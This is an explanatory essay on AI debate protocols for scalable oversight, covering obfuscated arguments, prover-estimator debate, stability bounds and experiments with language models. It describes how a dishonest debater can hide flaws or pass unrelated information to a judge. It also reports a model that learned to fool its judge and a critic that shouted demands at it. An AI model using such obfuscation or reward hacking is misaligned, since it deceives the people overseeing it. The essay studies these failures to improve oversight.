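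Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. Such an argument must either be fairly short or hold despite many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified this way. Experts rely on concepts and instincts learned from many examples, so they often have good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write down an argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

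Iterated amplification has the same weakness. It may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and it isn't always possible to tell the resulting tree from a good one without expanding all of it.

### Claims that can't both be true

The two claims about RSA-2048 also show why separate probabilities can mislead a judge. The honest debater thinks each claim has a 50% chance of being true. If the judge treats the claims as independent, they will calculate a 25% chance that both are true, when the actual chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of dependent answers. It resembles the trouble provers have with shared unknowns, because the debater knows something about the combination of claims but not about either claim alone.

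Their remedy is to have debaters answer each question assuming that the opponent's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater then gives the first claim a 50% chance and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. Multiplying these gives the right answer, zero.

This lets the honest debater state what they know, but it doesn't help anyone find the flaw. If the opponent divides the range into a million intervals, the honest debater can say that the last one must contain a factor if the others don't. A judge who searches that interval will almost certainly find nothing.

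### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by giving up recursion. One debater writes out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The other looks through it and points to a step that seems wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge has little to check however long the argument is, and an honest debater with limited computing power can still win.

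*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for questions that people don't always answer the same way. At each step, the first debater estimates the probability of a yes. The protocol uses random numbers from both debaters to draw an answer with that probability, and the argument continues from that answer. If the critic disputes an estimate, the debate stops and the judge samples many human answers to that question to check whether the estimate was close.

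The estimates need only be roughly right, which leaves the first debater some freedom. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can use this freedom to pass on information unrelated to the question, a little more at each step, and still win. A debate that reaches a correct verdict may therefore also have affected the judge in other ways.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write the argument out in full. For the program in the earlier example, this would mean writing documentation that already answered every plausible objection. Recursive debate was attractive because it seemed to make that work unnecessary.

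### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate goes back to recursion but changes who has to find the error. The prover answers the original question and splits it into subclaims. The estimator doesn't have to say which subclaim is wrong, only how likely each one is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
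2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These cover every combination of true and false, so the estimator can express that two subclaims can't both be true.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the question above. If the estimator's earlier figure differs from the result in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
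5. The prover picks one subclaim to continue with, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, human judgment replaces the implied probability, and the prover gains or loses accordingly.

The estimator's reward is always the negative of the prover's. The stakes rise from one level to the next, so a late correction can outweigh earlier losses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability. Without this initial reward, an honest prover would earn nothing from an honest estimator.

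Suppose the prover falsely claims that a large number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator assigns zero probability to the number being prime. It also assigns equal probability to each range being the only one that contains a factor, so each claim of "no factor here" gets 90%. These estimates are consistent with the first because exactly one of the ten claims must be false.

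The prover now has to find a mistake in these probabilities. If it says that 90% is too low for some range, it will gain 0.1 the nine times out of ten that it is right and lose 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, the prover would have to know where the factor is, whereas in ordinary recursive debate the estimator would have to know.

### Arguments that survive small errors

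A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose the number is prime, and the prover correctly claims that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can again say that the number isn't prime and give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Its first answer is completely wrong, but each probability is off by only 10 points. If the prover splits a range into ten smaller ones, the errors can shrink to one point each.

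The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε.

Their example of a stable argument is about whether most studies of a drug found that it works. Suppose 400 of 600 studies are favourable. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong before the favourable studies were no longer a majority. To deny this majority, an estimator has to lower the probabilities of the favourable studies by 25 points on average, so an honest prover can pick a study where the estimate is at least that far off. Here ρ is 4, so errors of one point per study can shift the conclusion by at most four points.

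If 50 of 99 studies are favourable, the result changes if even one of the 50 is wrong. The estimator can deny the majority by claiming that exactly one of them is wrong and that it doesn't know which. Its error is then only two points per study, and ρ is 50. When an argument needs all its subclaims, ρ equals the number of subclaims. This is true of the ten ranges and of any mathematical proof split into steps that must all be correct.

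The prover needs only one stable argument, even if it could also give many unstable ones. In code review, it might supply a large set of overlapping tests, so that the case for the program doesn't depend on any single test. Independent evidence is an obvious way to make arguments stable, but language models' votes on a single step were often not independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, ask whether human judges can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

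### What the proofs guarantee

If an honest prover can answer every subclaim in its argument, and the argument is ρ-stable at each of d levels, the prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one could.

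Only the first guarantee requires stability. A prover with an unstable argument for a true claim may lose, but instability doesn't help a prover get a false claim accepted. The protocol can reject good arguments because it has to avoid accepting bad ones that look the same.

The second guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof also shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to produce a similar estimator without them.

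The protocol also requires a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and would be impractically large for 600 studies, so a prover would have to arrange the studies in small groups. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, the gap in reward between honest and dishonest provers is so small that training might need about a million debates to detect it.

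The main theorem in the original 2025 paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors of the corrected version.

### How much this changes

Barnes praised the technical work when Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the first version, but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which a protocol that rejects both doesn't do. She also found the paper's title a little misleading.

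Jacob Pfau, who works on debate with Irving, replied that the result should be significant news for most people who knew about obfuscated arguments. Many of them had presumably worried that a dishonest debater would win, and under this protocol it wouldn't. Both points seem right, because the protocol protects the judge from false conclusions but doesn't make it possible to verify every argument whose individual steps a person can follow, which was the original hope.

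Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, the problem may be rare, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. The honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. For instance, mathematicians who know the theory behind a primality test can quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, but that knowledge doesn't help them find a factor.

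Irving agreed with her assessment and said that he and his colleagues planned more experiments with people and datasets designed to reveal obfuscation. He thought later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments to test whether judges almost always reached the right answer, not just whether they did slightly better than without a debate.

Another commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar systems with access to the same knowledge, and that the guarantee fails if the prover is much stronger. A third asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as finding pleasant claims more probable. Irving accepted that this is a serious problem. Debate is a faster way of reaching the conclusion that people would reach by judging every branch, so it can't correct a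 bias that affects all their judgments.

### Picking subclaims at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors, and wins at once if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues from there.

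If the first debater says that 400 of 600 studies are favourable when at most 300 are, at least 100 of the 400 must be wrong. A random pick from the 400 finds one of these at least a quarter of the time. Over five such levels, the chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch the lie with 99% probability. The second debater doesn't need to know which studies are bad. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every individual question, not just on average.

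Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgments is to ask for them. If the best available argument is a tree of depth d and every split has sensitivity ρ, finding a false claim at the bottom takes on the order of ρᵈ questions. When every subclaim matters, ρ is the number of subclaims in each split, and ρᵈ is the size of the whole tree. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that we can trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. Nobody yet knows how to design a better protocol, but one might exploit structure in how people judge or the limits of the dishonest debater.

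### Experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted away from the original question and the estimator kept giving probabilities near 50%. But the models were very small, at one to eight billion parameters, and the debates were shallow. Guan and Hou say they didn't test obfuscation, because training failed before it became an issue.

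Simpler forms of debate have worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, one model solves competition mathematics problems, another criticises the solution, and a third judges. Without a critic, the first model learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, accuracy levelled off at a higher point, closing about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers. However, the critic wrote in capital letters and included demands that the judge reject the solution. In early runs accuracy collapsed, which the researchers fixed by limiting the length of the criticism.

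In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped judges more than hearing from a single AI adviser, but only judges above a certain level of ability. We can learn little about obfuscation from any of these results. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiment, the judge read the whole exchange, so there were no unexamined branches.

### Checking every step

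A proof assistant avoids the problem because it checks every step. If one step in a million is wrong, Lean rejects the proof, and nobody has to guess where to look. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which depend on one another in a way that would make them a very poor subject for a debate, but a program can still check all of them.

The burden of proof is also different. A false subclaim can survive a recursive debate because nobody finds the flaw in it, whereas a claim in Lean remains unproved until someone supplies a proof. A debater could write a proof sketch that RSA-2048 is prime from "no factor below X" and "no factor from X upwards", and Lean would accept the sketch. But both claims would still need proofs, and nobody could prove a false one.

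Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Suppose engineers argue that a bridge is safe using a long calculation and 20 measurements. Lean could check the calculation, however many steps it has. But if an error in any one measurement could mean the bridge is unsafe, the part of the argument that relies on measurements would still be unstable. The engineers would have to measure each quantity several times, by independent methods, before a debate could settle that part.
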